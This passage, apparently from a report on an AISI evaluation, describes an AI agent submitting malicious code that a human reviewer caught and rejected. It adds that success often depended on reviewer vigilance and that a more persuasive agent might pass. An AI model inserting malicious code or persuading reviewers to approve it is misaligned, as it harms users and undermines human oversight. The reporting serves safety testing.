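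In AISI's test, a human reviewer noticed the malicious code and refused to approve it. The institute acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The same reviewer might not catch a more persuasive agent.
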